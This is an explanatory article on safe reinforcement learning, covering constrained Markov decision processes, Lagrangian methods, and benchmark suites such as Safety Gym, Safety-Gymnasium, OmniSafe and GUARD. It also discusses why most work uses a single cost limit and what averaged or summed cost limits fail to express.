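# Scaling safe reinforcement learning beyond one cost signal and small state-action spaces

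## What problem does safe reinforcement learning solve?

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns through trial and error to make decisions that earn a numerical reward. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep one or more measured kinds of harm or resource use below limits set by a designer. It is mainly applied where a bad decision does real damage, such as in robots working near people, self-driving cars and medical treatment. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) defines the goal as earning as much reward as possible while satisfying safety constraints, both while the agent learns and after its release.

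The theory has allowed any number of limits since the 1990s, but most algorithms and test tasks have used one limit and small simulated robots. Handling more limits and larger problems raises three difficulties that are easy to confuse. A designer has to express the safety requirement in a form an algorithm can use, the algorithm has to find a good policy under that requirement, and the agent has to gather enough data to tell whether the policy meets it.

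### An agent with only a reward

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, introduces Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks such as driving a small wheeled robot to a marked spot on a floor. At each time step the robot is in a state, which includes everything that affects what happens next, such as its position, its speed and the locations of obstacles. The robot then takes an action, which for the simplest robot in the suite consists of one number for turning and another for driving forward or backward. The simulator moves the robot to a new state and gives it a reward, such as a small bonus for getting closer to the goal.

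A policy, π for short, is the rule that assigns a probability to each action in each state. To compare policies, researchers add up the rewards along the way, usually with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards: a reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times its face value. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies a hundred steps away counts for about 0.37 now. Since chance plays a part in both the robot's choices and the world's response, the quantity of interest is an average over all the ways an episode might go, the expected return:

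J_r(π) = E[ r(s_0, a_0) + γ r(s_1, a_1) + γ² r(s_2, a_2) + … ]

A problem of this form is a Markov decision process (MDP), meaning that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest J_r.

The floor in Safety Gym has circles that stand for dangerous areas and small blocks that stand for fragile vases. If the reward doesn't depend on them, a robot that has learned the task well will drive through them whenever that shortens the trip.

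### The constrained Markov decision process

A cost signal is a number the agent receives at each step, separately from the reward, that measures one kind of harm or resource use. Safety Gym reports a separate cost signal for each kind of hazard, typically 1 at steps where the robot engages in that hazard's unsafe behavior and 0 otherwise. The expected total of a cost, J_c(π), is defined like the expected return, with costs in place of rewards.

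A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with m cost signals c_1, …, c_m and a cost limit d_i for each one. The problem is to

maximise J_r(π) subject to J_ci(π) ≤ d_i for every i = 1, …, m.

A policy is feasible if it meets every limit. If no feasible policy exists, the problem has no solution, so theoretical work generally assumes that at least one exists.

This definition allows any number of costs, m. Kushwaha and colleagues write it with m costs and trace the framework to a 1999 work by the mathematician Eitan Altman. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) had already covered maximising one discounted reward under several inequality constraints. Even so, recent papers often use a single cost, as *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does.

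The limits apply to averages. A policy that incurs a cost of 10 on one trip in five and no cost on the others has an expected cost of 2, so it satisfies a limit of 2. A state-wise constraint is stricter because it must hold at every state the agent visits.

### Why designers keep cost apart from reward

A designer could instead choose a penalty weight w and train the agent on reward minus w times cost, but w does not directly specify how much cost the agent will incur. Ray and colleagues write that there is "no invertible map" from a desired safety level to the right weight that a designer could check before running the algorithm. The agent learns unsafe behaviour if the weight is too small and may learn nothing useful if it is too large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a penalty of 100 for a collision, where the agent will still collide if doing so leads to more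 than 100 in reward. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) points out that the right weight also depends on how the environment responds to actions, which nobody knows at the outset in reinforcement learning.

In practice the designer guesses a weight, trains, measures the cost and guesses again. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) give two examples of this difficulty in *Position*. In one, a neural network had to have at least half its parameters set to zero, and a systematic search over penalty weights took seven full training runs to get within a percentage point of that target. In the other, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude, and none gave an average of 70%. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or below, and the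 six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search might have found a weight that worked. An adaptive weight, of the kind described below, hit the target for 15 of 20 settings of its step size. Both experiments used ordinary supervised learning, so they are evidence about how penalty weights behave in general, but weaker evidence about agents whose data change as they learn.

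Penalty weights are harder to guess when there are several costs, because the weights have to be right in combination and the costs may be in different units. A variant that penalizes only the cost above the limit includes the limit in the formula, but *CSPO* (2026) notes that such smooth penalties generally match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight grows without bound, and that large weights can make training noisy and the resulting policy overly cautious.

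Ramirez and colleagues also argue that cost limits improve accountability. If a requirement exists only as a penalty weight, somebody can relax it by lowering the weight, and the change looks like routine tuning. A cost limit is a claim about the finished system that others can check. Cost limits also suit many safety requirements because, as Ray and colleagues observe, reducing a hazard beyond a certain point usually brings no meaningful benefit, and the limit marks that point.

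Ramirez and colleagues accept that a penalty works better than a constraint for a soft preference with no natural threshold, and that moderate tuning often gives acceptable results. Ray and colleagues discuss the objection that designers still have to write the cost functions and may get them wrong, so constraints only shift the problem of specifying good behaviour. They answer that costs, like rewards, can come from human feedback, and that a rule such as "do not strike a person" should transfer between tasks more easily than a reward for assembling a particular product. That seems right, but cost limits cannot restrain harms that the cost signals don't measure.

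### The Lagrangian and its multipliers

The most common way to solve a CMDP keeps the penalty weights but lets the algorithm find them. Each cost i gets a multiplier λ_i ≥ 0, and the algorithm works with the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − Σ λ_i (J_ci(π) − d_i)

For fixed multipliers, the terms λ_i d_i do not depend on the policy. Maximising L is therefore an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the modified reward r − Σ λ_i c_i, and any standard algorithm can work on it. The multipliers then respond to the measured costs:

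λ_i ← max(0, λ_i + η (J_ci(π) − d_i))

Here η is a small step size. When cost i exceeds its limit, the bracket is positive and the penalty on that cost rises, and when the cost is below the limit, the penalty falls. The multiplier has a floor at zero because a negative value would reward the agent for causing harm. Ramirez and colleagues note that a fixed penalty is the special case η = 0.

The method looks for the multipliers that minimise the highest value of L any policy can achieve. It minimises because raising a multiplier lowers L without bound for a policy that breaks the matching limit, but never lowers it for a feasible policy. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues cite earlier work showing that, for constrained reinforcement learning, the value of this min-max problem equals the best reward a feasible policy can earn. Recovering the policy is harder, as a small example shows.

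### Two routes and one limit

Suppose the robot can reach its goal by two routes. The fast route has reward 10 and cost 4, and the slow route has reward 6 and cost 1. The limit on expected cost is 2. (For a CMDP this small, a linear programme would give the answer exactly, but it is easy to work out by hand.)

Let p be the probability of taking the fast route. Expected reward is 6 + 4p and expected cost is 1 + 3p. The limit requires 1 + 3p ≤ 2, so p can be at most 1/3. Since reward rises with p, the best policy takes the fast route one time in three, for an expected reward of 7.33 and an expected cost of 2. A robot that had to take the same route every time would have to take the slow one, for an expected reward of 6.

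With a multiplier λ on cost, the fast route scores 10 − 4λ and the slow route scores 6 − λ. Both score 4.67 at λ = 4/3. Adding back the constant λd = 2.67 gives 7.33, the same as the best feasible reward. The multiplier also shows how much expected reward rises when the cost limit is relaxed by one unit. Raising the limit from 2 to 3 would allow p = 2/3 and an expected reward of 8.67, a gain of 4/3.

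With a fixed weight below 4/3, the robot always takes the fast route and the cost is 4, twice the limit. Above 4/3, it always takes the slow route, the cost is 1, and it gives up reward it could safely have had. At exactly 4/3, every mixture of the two routes scores the same, so an agent trained with that weight has no reason to take the fast route exactly one time in three. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) makes the general point that the best policy for a CMDP maximises the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier, but many other policies may too, and they need not satisfy the constraint.

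The multiplier update behaves differently. Here, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the robot switches to the higher-scoring route before each update.

| Round | λ | Route taken | Cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0, 0.2, … , 1.2 | fast | 4 | +0.2 each round |
| 8 | 1.4 | slow | 1 | −0.1 |
| 9 | 1.3 | fast | 4 | +0.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 | slow | 1 | −0.1 |
| 11 | 1.4 | slow | 1 | −0.1 |
| 12 | 1.3 | fast | 4 | +0.2 |

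From round 9 onwards, the policies repeat in the order fast, slow, slow. Each cycle has an average cost of 2 and an average reward of 7.33, so the sequence mixes the two routes in the right proportion, even though no single policy does. Stopping training at round 12 and keeping that policy would produce a robot that always takes the fast route.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove a general version of this. Their example is an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the remaining time as possible in a third. They show that if the multipliers keep updating while the agent acts, its long-run behaviour meets the requirements, and its reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where B bounds how far any one-step signal can lie from its target. The guarantee applies to the whole sequence of actions, not to the policy at any particular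 round. They therefore give the multipliers to the policy as extra inputs and keep updating them after training ends.

Random choice is therefore part of the solution to many CMDPs, though usually a small part. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that, when a feasible policy exists, a problem with M constraints has an optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a policy with no randomness. With one constraint, such a policy chooses randomly between two actions in at most one state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* objects that people may not accept an engineered system, such as a self-driving car, that acts at random, since its decisions are harder to explain or reproduce. But the best non-random policy can be much worse than the best random one, and even finding out whether a feasible non-random policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known method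 solves every case efficiently as problems grow.

### When the robot has to estimate its costs

The two-route calculation used known rewards and costs. A learning robot has to estimate them from experience, which requires further tools.

A cost critic is a learned function that predicts the future total of a cost from a given state, or from a state and an action. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) defines the critic's target as the usual value function with cost in place of reward. The critic lets the algorithm judge a single action, such as a turn towards a vase, without waiting for the episode to end.

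These predictions come from data that the current policy collected. If the next policy behaves very differently, it will visit unfamiliar states, where the predictions may be badly wrong. Some algorithms restrict each update to a trust region, which is the set of new policies close enough to the current one for the predictions to be reliable.

The feasibility margin, ζ, is how far below the limits the safest policy can stay. In the example, the slow route costs 1 against a limit of 2, so ζ = 1. With several costs, a single policy must stay at least ζ below every limit. The theorem of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assumes that some positive margin exists. Its size matters when costs are uncertain. If the slow route cost 1.9, overestimating that cost by 0.2 would make a solvable problem look impossible.

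### Safety during training and safety afterwards

The CMDP defines which policies are acceptable, but not how the agent should behave while it is still looking for one. In the table above, the robot exceeds the limit in each of the first seven rounds because the multiplier starts at zero and takes time to grow. The average cost is 3.4 over the first ten rounds and still slightly above the limit, at 2.14, after a hundred. These early violations do no harm in a simulator, but a real robot would break vases.

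Ray and colleagues expected more training to take place in the real world in cases where simulators are not good enough, so they proposed measuring safety during training separately from the safety of the final policy. They record the final policy's average reward and cost per episode, and the training run's cost rate, which is its total cost divided by its total number of steps.

A safety method can reduce the final policy's violations much more than it reduces the cost incurred during training. On 18 Safety Gym tasks, adding a Lagrangian penalty to Proximal Policy Optimization, a standard algorithm, cut the amount by which cost exceeded the limit at the end of training to 2.6% of its level without the penalty. The cost rate over the whole of training fell only to about 25% of its level without the penalty. Some of the remaining cost was within the limit, but a report on the final policy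 alone would have left it out. The penalty also reduced average reward to 24% of what the unconstrained agent earned.

Wachi and colleagues describe work on planetary exploration and medical treatment in which a safety condition must hold at every step, even while the agent is still learning. In the usual constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), safety during learning is only summarized by the cost rate, which is the average cost per step over training. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a dangerous start may barely affect the cost rate of a very long run, and that a run whose cost varies widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

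## Why do most methods and test tasks use one cost and small robots?

Most methods and test tasks use one cost and small robots because of the software that researchers use to test their algorithms, above all Safety Gym. The constrained Markov decision process itself allows multiple costs and larger robots. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, defined their problem with k separate costs but combined all the safety requirements into one cost for their experiments. Several later suites kept the same arrangement. By 2022, Safety Gym was one of the most popular public benchmarks in the field, according to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022).

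### The robots, tasks and hazards of Safety Gym

Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because papers used different tasks and procedures, which made methods hard to compare. An earlier suite of simple grid worlds had only one environment for testing safe exploration. Safety Gym's tasks are far larger than a grid world, and Ray and colleagues call them high-dimensional. Its robots are small only compared with the machines people would eventually like to control.

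There are three robots. Point, the simplest, has one control for turning and one for driving. Car also has two controls, one for each driven wheel, but it has to coordinate them to turn or go straight. Doggo walks on four legs, with two controls at each hip and one at each knee, so each action consists of 12 numbers.

The robots have sensors for their own motion and a simulated lidar that detects nearby objects in each direction, with separate readings for each kind of object. Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal*, a documentation page for the same task in a 2023 successor suite, lists 16 lidar readings for the goal, 16 for dangerous areas and 16 for vases. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) lists another 12 readings from Point's own sensors and 24 from Car's, which makes 60 readings in total for Point and 72 for Car. Because each kind of object has separate lidar readings, adding a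 new kind of hazard usually enlarges the observation as well.

Each robot has three tasks: reaching a marked spot (Goal), pressing a highlighted button (Button) and pushing a box to a marked spot (Push). Each task has three levels. The nine environments at level 0 contain nothing dangerous and only check whether an algorithm can learn the task. The other 18 have hazards, which are more densely packed at level 2 than at level 1. The simulator rearranges the floor at the start of every episode, so a robot cannot succeed by memorising one safe path.

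Besides the dangerous circles and vases, the hazards include fixed pillars, moving objects called gremlins, and buttons the robot should not press. At level 1, Goal and Push penalise only the dangerous circles. At level 2, Goal adds vases and Push adds pillars. Button penalises circles, gremlins and wrong buttons at both levels. Twelve of the 18 tasks involve at least two kinds of harm.

### Several cost signals, one limit

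Safety Gym reports a combined cost alongside the separate cost signals. Ray and colleagues used only the combined cost, which was 1 if the robot did anything unsafe at that step and 0 otherwise. They set its limit at 25 per episode. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so a robot could behave unsafely on an average of 2.5% of its steps and still satisfy the constraint.

In a Button task, a robot that spends 25 steps in dangerous circles and never touches a gremlin has the same cost as one that hits gremlins on 25 steps and avoids the circles. If both happen in the same step, the combined cost counts them once, so nobody can recover the separate totals from it. Ray and colleagues defend their cost rate by arguing that equal sums of cost typically correspond to equal amounts of risk. That is reasonable when the hazards do similar harm, but a designer who cares much more about collisions than about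 crossing a line on the floor would want two limits.

A single cost made it simple to rank algorithms. Under the rules Ray and colleagues set, any agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it. Between two agents that meet it, one ranks higher if it has a higher reward or a lower cost rate and is no worse on the other measure. To average over tasks with different scales, they divided each result by that of unconstrained Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) on the same task.

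### What the 2019 comparison found

The study compared two unconstrained algorithms, PPO and Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), with three constrained ones: Lagrangian versions of PPO and TRPO, and Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which works within a trust region and recalculates its penalty weight from scratch at each update. Point and Car trained for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three random seeds per task.

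On average over the 18 tasks, CPO earned 78% of unconstrained PPO's reward but removed only about 41% of PPO's excess cost, meaning the amount above the limit of 25. TRPO with a Lagrangian penalty removed 98% of the excess and earned 33% of PPO's reward.

| Robot | PPO-Lagrangian: reward / excess | TRPO-Lagrangian: reward / excess | CPO: reward / excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point | 35% / 5% | 57% / 1% | 101% / 35% |
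| Car | 37% / 0.4% | 37% / 2% | 79% / 36% |
| Doggo | 0% / 2% | 5% / 2% | 55% / 107% |

CPO failed to fully satisfy the cost limit on almost all the tasks, which Ray and colleagues attribute to errors in its approximations. This contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. Achiam, the first author of that paper, also co-wrote the new one. Ray and colleagues also warn that they tuned all the algorithms by hand and that none of the results shows the best a method can do.

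Some of CPO's deficit seems to come from the code. Ji and colleagues compared their own version of CPO with the one OpenAI released with Safety Gym, on four Point and Car tasks. The cost was between 2 and 3.7 times the limit with OpenAI's code and between 1.1 and 1.75 times with theirs, though their version earned less reward on all four tasks. Their version of TRPO-Lagrangian stayed closer to the limit on every task, at between 0.9 and 1.3 times, so CPO still did worse, but by a smaller margin than with OpenAI's code.

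Doggo's results were the most discouraging. Unconstrained training taught it to walk and earn high rewards, and constrained training produced useful behaviour in several of the Point tasks, but no method got Doggo to earn high rewards while respecting the cost limit. The Lagrangian versions kept costs low but accomplished almost nothing. A robot that barely moves rarely hits anything, so a small excess over the limit is weak evidence on its own that a method works. CPO earned some reward, but exceeded the limit by slightly more than unconstrained PPO did.

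### What later suites kept and changed

The first successors mostly added more types of robots. Bullet-Safety-Gym uses a different physics simulator and adds robots and tasks. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) write in *GUARD* that its robots are realistic but of few types, and that its tasks only involve navigation. Yuan, Hall and colleagues (2021) built *safe-control-gym* to compare reinforcement learning with methods from control engineering, so it lets users specify constraints, read the equations of motion and inject disturbances. Its systems are simple, such as a pole balanced on a cart and small drones that move in one or two dimensions.

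Safety-Gymnasium is a more direct continuation. Ji and colleagues kept Point, Car and Doggo and added a racing car and a four-legged robot called Ant, which has 8 controls and 40 readings from its own sensors. In other tasks, a simulated body, such as a humanoid, earns reward for moving fast but incurs a cost at each step above a speed limit. They evaluated 16 algorithms on 54 environments, eight of which divide one body among several agents. Their problem definition allows multiple costs, but they report results for one cost per task, with the same limit of 25 that Ray and colleagues used.

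Even tasks with several natural limits use one cost. In one of the suite's tasks, two robotic hands throw and catch a ball, and one version restricts the angles of three finger joints. The cost is 1 if any of these joints leaves its permitted range, so the algorithm can't use the cost to identify which one did. The example program on Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* page also keeps one running total for reward and one for cost.

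OmniSafe, a software library that shares several authors with Safety-Gymnasium, has an even narrower selection. Its *On-Policy Algorithms* page lists results for 20 algorithms on 14 tasks, again with one cost and a limit of 25. Six tasks involve speed limits, and the other eight are navigation tasks that use only Point and Car. None of the tasks uses Doggo, the robot on which constrained methods had done worst.

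GUARD has eight robots, including drones and robot arms, and 72 predefined test tasks. Each task has a set number of hazards of one type, such as eight dangerous areas or eight "ghosts" that chase the robot. GUARD's drone has 4 controls and its robot arms have 3 and 6, while Safety Gym's Doggo has 12. GUARD's humanoid has only 6 because Zhao and colleagues fixed its arms in place. They nonetheless criticise Safety Gym for lacking high-dimensional robots such as drones and arms.

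| Suite | Robot with the most controls in the comparison | Numbers in each action | Costs constrained | Limit per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Doggo | 12 | 1 | 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Humanoid | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| OmniSafe | Humanoid | 17 | 1 | 25 |
| GUARD | Walker, a two-legged robot | 10 | 1 | 0 |

GUARD sets its cost limit to zero, which makes using a single cost less of a problem. Nonnegative costs sum to zero only if each one is zero, so a combined limit of zero is equivalent to separate limits of zero. But a zero limit also leaves no feasibility margin, and much of the theory assumes a positive margin. In practice, Zhao and colleagues found that CPO and the Lagrangian methods had difficulty reaching zero violations.

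### Large robots and crowded floors

Constrained methods have sometimes worked on robots with a dozen or more controls, despite earlier failures on Doggo. In Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lagrangian kept 72% of unconstrained PPO's reward on the humanoid, with a cost of 19 against the limit of 25. When Doggo had to run in a circle without crossing a boundary, PPO-Lagrangian kept 77% of the reward at a cost of 11.5. These robots are among the largest in any of the suites, but the costs in these tasks depend on something simple, such as speed or position relative to a fixed line.

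Navigation among scattered obstacles is much harder, even for small robots. On level 1 of Goal, the best method that met the cost limit earned a little over half of unconstrained PPO's reward with Car, and about 30% with Doggo. Level 2 has more dangerous areas, and vases also count toward the cost. There, the figures fell to about 10% for Car and less than 1% for Doggo. None of the eight constrained methods earned more than 0.28 with Doggo on level 2, whereas unconstrained PPO earned 42. Difficulty therefore depends on both the robot's body and the obstacles, and both contribute to Doggo's failure on level 2.

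The same pattern appears in the 2019 data. TRPO-Lagrangian earned 51% of PPO's reward on level 1 tasks and 15% on level 2 tasks, averaged over all three robots.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effect of robot complexity by giving each robot the same Goal task with eight static hazards. To their surprise, they found no clear trend in reward or cost across their three families of algorithms. Lagrangian methods did poorly with the arms, which have at most six controls, but moderately well with legged robots. CPO and a close relative kept earning high rewards on complex robots but stopped learning safe behaviour beyond a certain point. The number of controls is therefore at best a rough guide to difficulty, and only adding bigger robots to a benchmark may not capture what makes a task hard.

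Researchers prefer small robots largely because they take less computation to train. Doggo needed ten times as many training steps as Point or Car. Ray and colleagues call the full set of 18 tasks computationally taxing and recommend six for researchers with small budgets. Four of these use Point, one uses Car and one uses Doggo. Only two penalise more than one kind of hazard, so the smaller set reinforces the preference for one cost as well as for small robots. OmniSafe's comparison covers 280 combinations of algorithm and task. With five random seeds each, as in the script it supplies, this requires 1,400 training runs of 10 million steps, and OmniSafe ran its tests on ordinary processors. Computation is less of an obstacle with simulators that run many copies of a task in parallel on graphics chips, like the one Ji and colleagues used for their robotic hands.

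### Are there good reasons to use one cost?

The most persuasive reason for using one cost is that tuning is harder with several. Ji and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods are sensitive to the multiplier's starting value and step size. A high starting value makes early exploration safer but can stop the agent from learning the task, and a low one delays safe behaviour. If the step size is too large, the cost swings above and below its limit, and if it is too small, training is slow. Testing every combination of five starting values and five step sizes per multiplier takes 25 training runs with one multiplier and 625 with two. Using the same settings for every multiplier keeps the number at 25, but may work badly if the costs have very different scales.

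A second cost also needs a second cost critic, but this is a weaker reason. The networks in these studies are small. Ray and colleagues used two hidden layers of 256 units, so a critic that takes Point's 60 observations has roughly 82,000 parameters. An extra critic also needs no extra experience, since the simulator outputs every cost at every step. The main drawback is that it adds another set of predictions that can be wrong.

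Results with one cost are easier to present. Ray and colleagues could show each task with three curves, for reward, cost and cost rate, and a dashed line for the limit. With two costs, their ranking rule may not settle which of two safe agents is better. If one spends less time in dangerous areas and the other hits fewer gremlins, somebody has to decide which harm matters more. Adding the costs together makes that decision implicitly, by giving each kind of harm the same weight.

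Researchers probably keep using one cost and small robots mainly so that they can compare their results with earlier papers. A researcher who uses one cost and a limit of 25 can compare new results with those from Safety Gym, Safety-Gymnasium and OmniSafe. But the published numbers are less comparable than they look. For PPO-Lagrangian on Car's level 1 Button task, Ji and colleagues report an average cost of 12, less than half the limit. OmniSafe lists 55.5 for the same algorithm, task and limit, with a standard deviation of about 90. Differences this large between two implementations could easily hide the difference between two algorithms.

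There is also a mathematical convenience, since the update in some methods, including CPO, has a simple formula when there is only one constraint.

Some researchers have used more than one cost. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' 2021 example of an agent dividing its time between regions has two constraints. Many standard algorithms could also handle more costs without a change in their basic design. The Lagrangian method has a multiplier for each cost, and in the equations that Zhao and colleagues give, a 2020 method based on barrier functions adds one barrier for each constraint. Single-cost papers were still appearing in 2026, but researchers can try several limits without building a new simulator, because Safety Gym has reported its costs separately since 2019.

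## What can one limit on total cost not express?

The usual benchmark constraint, an expected total cost of at most 25, combines costs in three ways. The environment combines different hazards into one cost at each step, the total sums these costs over an episode, and the expectation averages the totals over episodes. Each discards information a designer might care about. Keeping that information usually requires more constraints, a larger state, or both.

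### Adding different hazards together

Suppose a designer will tolerate an average of 1 collision and 24 light contacts per episode. If each event adds 1 to a single combined cost with a limit of 25, the limit also allows an average of 20 collisions and 5 light contacts.

A single cap on the sum cannot match the designer's two limits, even if each cost is divided by its own limit before adding, so that a collision counts as 1 and a light contact as 1/24. With a cap of 1, a policy with 20 collisions and 5 contacts scores 20.2 and fails, as it should. But a policy with 1 collision and 24 contacts scores 2 and also fails, even though it meets both limits. Raising the cap to 2 admits that policy, but it also admits one with 2 collisions and no contacts, which exceeds the collision limit.

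| Collisions | Light contacts | Separate limits of 1 and 24 | Plain sum, cap 25 | Rescaled sum, cap 1 | Rescaled sum, cap 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| 1 | 24 | allowed | allowed | rejected | allowed |
| 2 | 0 | rejected | allowed | rejected | allowed |
| 20 | 5 | rejected | allowed | rejected | rejected |

No choice of weights makes a limit on a weighted sum equivalent to separate limits on each cost. On a graph with collisions on one axis and contacts on the other, the separate limits allow a rectangle whose far corner is at 1 collision and 24 contacts. A limit on a weighted sum allows a triangle between the axes and a sloping line, which can't include that corner without extending past both sides of the rectangle. The mismatch grows with the number of costs. If each cost is divided by its own limit and the sum is capped at 1, the cap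 allows half of the original region for two costs, a sixth for three and 1/120 for five.

A more complex rule for each step, such as Safety Gym's rule of assigning a cost of 1 if anything unsafe happens, still produces a weighted count of steps and therefore a straight line. Taking the larger of the two rescaled totals would reproduce the rectangle exactly, but the totals can be compared only once they are known, so no per-step cost can replace that comparison.

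If the designer already knew the multipliers λ_i that solve the problem with separate limits, the best feasible policy would also be a best policy under the single limit Σ λ_i J_ci ≤ Σ λ_i d_i. The line would then touch the rectangle at the point where the best policy lies. But the designer would have to solve the original problem to find these multipliers. Even then, as in the two-route example, other policies may score equally well under the weighted limit while breaking one of the separate limits.

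In the level 2 Goal task with the Car robot, the benchmark's single cost combines entering dangerous areas, touching vases and setting vases in motion. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (Moghimi and Ávila Pires, 2026) separates these costs and trains an agent that accepts a budget for each. With all three budgets at zero, the agent earned a reward of about zero. Raising only the budget for dangerous areas to 25 increased the reward to 2.4, while the same change gave 2.2 for touching vases and 6.6 for moving them. Raising the budgets for dangerous areas and moving vases together gave 13.3. A designer can use these results to see which requirements reduce the reward most, information that a combined limit would hide.

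With a budget of 15 for each of the three hazards, the agent earned a reward of 14.15 at a total cost of 12.45. The same method with one combined cost earned 12.5 at a total cost of 17.2. The separate version also had a cost critic for each hazard, so the separate limits may not account for all of the improvement. With all three budgets set to zero, this version still incurred a cost of 2.7 per episode from dangerous areas.

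### Averaging over episodes

One policy incurs a cost of 20 in every episode. Another incurs no cost in 98 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 1,000 in each of the other two. Both average 20, so both satisfy a limit of 25. In Safety Gym, a robot following the second policy would behave unsafely at all 1,000 steps of those two episodes.

A limit on the average can even favour erratic behaviour. Moghimi and Ávila Pires give the example of an agent that can stop or continue, and collects 1 each time it continues. It should collect as much as possible, but no more than 1. If the limit applies to the average and the agent cannot remember what it has collected, its best policy is to continue with probability 1/(1 + γ), about one half for γ = 0.99. It then collects nothing in about half of the episodes and exceeds the limit in about a quarter. An agent that remembers what it has collected can collect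 exactly 1 in every episode.

One alternative is a chance constraint, which limits how often something bad happens. Wachi and colleagues define a version that caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state:

P(s_t is unsafe for at least one t) ≤ δ

It is hard to directly limit the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode to δ, so researchers often limit the expected number of unsafe steps to δ instead. This is safe because the probability can't exceed the expected number. But it may be far too strict. Suppose every episode that goes wrong contains 50 unsafe steps. To keep the chance of a bad episode at or below 1%, the replacement allows at most 0.01 unsafe steps per episode on average, which permits only one bad episode in 5,000 instead of one in 100.

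A designer can also cap the probability that the total cost exceeds a limit, but this ignores the size of the excess. A rule that at most 5% of episodes may have a total cost above 25 allows the erratic policy, and would still allow it if its bad episodes each had a total cost of 26 or a million.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes size into account. It is the average cost of the worst episodes, for example the worst 5%. For a total cost Z and a worst fraction α, one way to write it is

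CVaR_α(Z) = min over ν of { ν + E[max(0, Z − ν)] / α }

The worst 5% of the erratic policy's episodes are the 2% that cost 1,000 and another 3% that cost nothing, so its CVaR is 400. The steady policy's CVaR is 20. The formula replaces the tail with an ordinary average and one extra number, ν, which the algorithm can adjust along with the policy, so a Lagrangian method can handle the constraint.

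Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose a related quantity, the average excess over a budget b:

E[max(0, Z − b)]

With b = 25, the average excess is 19.5 for the erratic policy and zero for the steady one. An episode whose cost is below the budget cannot offset one whose cost is above it, because its excess counts as zero.

Moghimi and Ávila Pires built their agent on Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that learns from stored experience. The agent observes the cost so far minus the budget, which gives it the memory needed in the stop-or-continue example. Its cost critic predicts the whole distribution of the remaining cost, since the mean alone doesn't determine how often the total will exceed the budget. A multiplier then penalises the excess. Because the excess can never be negative, a limit of exactly zero would leave no feasibility margin and the multiplier could never fall, so they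 allow a small tolerance. They also vary the budget at random during training, so a user can choose a new one later without retraining.

The comparison of several versions used the level 1 Goal task with Car, a budget of 25, and 1,000 test episodes for each of five training runs.

| What the agent limits | Reward | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
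| Average cost, no running count | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Average cost, with running count | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Average excess, trained for this budget | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
| Average excess, random budgets (full method) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

All four versions satisfy the benchmark's limit, yet those that limit average cost go over the budget in about three episodes out of ten. Limiting the excess makes this much rarer but reduces the reward by between 9% and 18%. Some excess remains, although the constraint formally allows none.

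The full method matched or beat every earlier method that Moghimi and Ávila Pires tested on six speed-limit tasks, and beat them all on 16 navigation tasks. Much of this lead probably doesn't come from how it treats risk. On the task in the table, the best earlier reward they cite within the limit is 29.1, while their own simplest version, with an ordinary limit on average cost, earned 36.7. They acknowledge that design choices such as the critic also help. The clearest benefit of limiting the excess here is fewer bad episodes.

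### Adding up the steps of an episode

A total also ignores when the costs occur. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) shows two paths with similar total costs around a circular forbidden zone. One path has eight unsafe steps in a row, while the other never has more than three in a row. Eckel et al. argue that long violations do more harm than occasional ones, and that short crossings teach the agent more about where the boundary lies.

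Expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC) is based on the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the episode's length. It takes the largest of these fractions in each batch of episodes and averages them over batches. The reported results use only the highest-scoring tenth of batches, to focus on the most dangerous exploration, and show each third of training separately.

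EMCC can distinguish algorithms that have the same cost rate. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a small test task with 50-step episodes, CPO and a version of SAC that limits CVaR both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO had an EMCC of 0.20 and the SAC version had 0.50, which means that in the worst batches their longest violations lasted about 10 and 25 steps, respectively.

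Dividing by episode length also corrects for robots that fail early. In a hopping task where a fall ends the episode, TRPO-Lagrangian initially had lower average costs than another SAC variant, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC in the first third of training was higher (0.85 versus 0.76).

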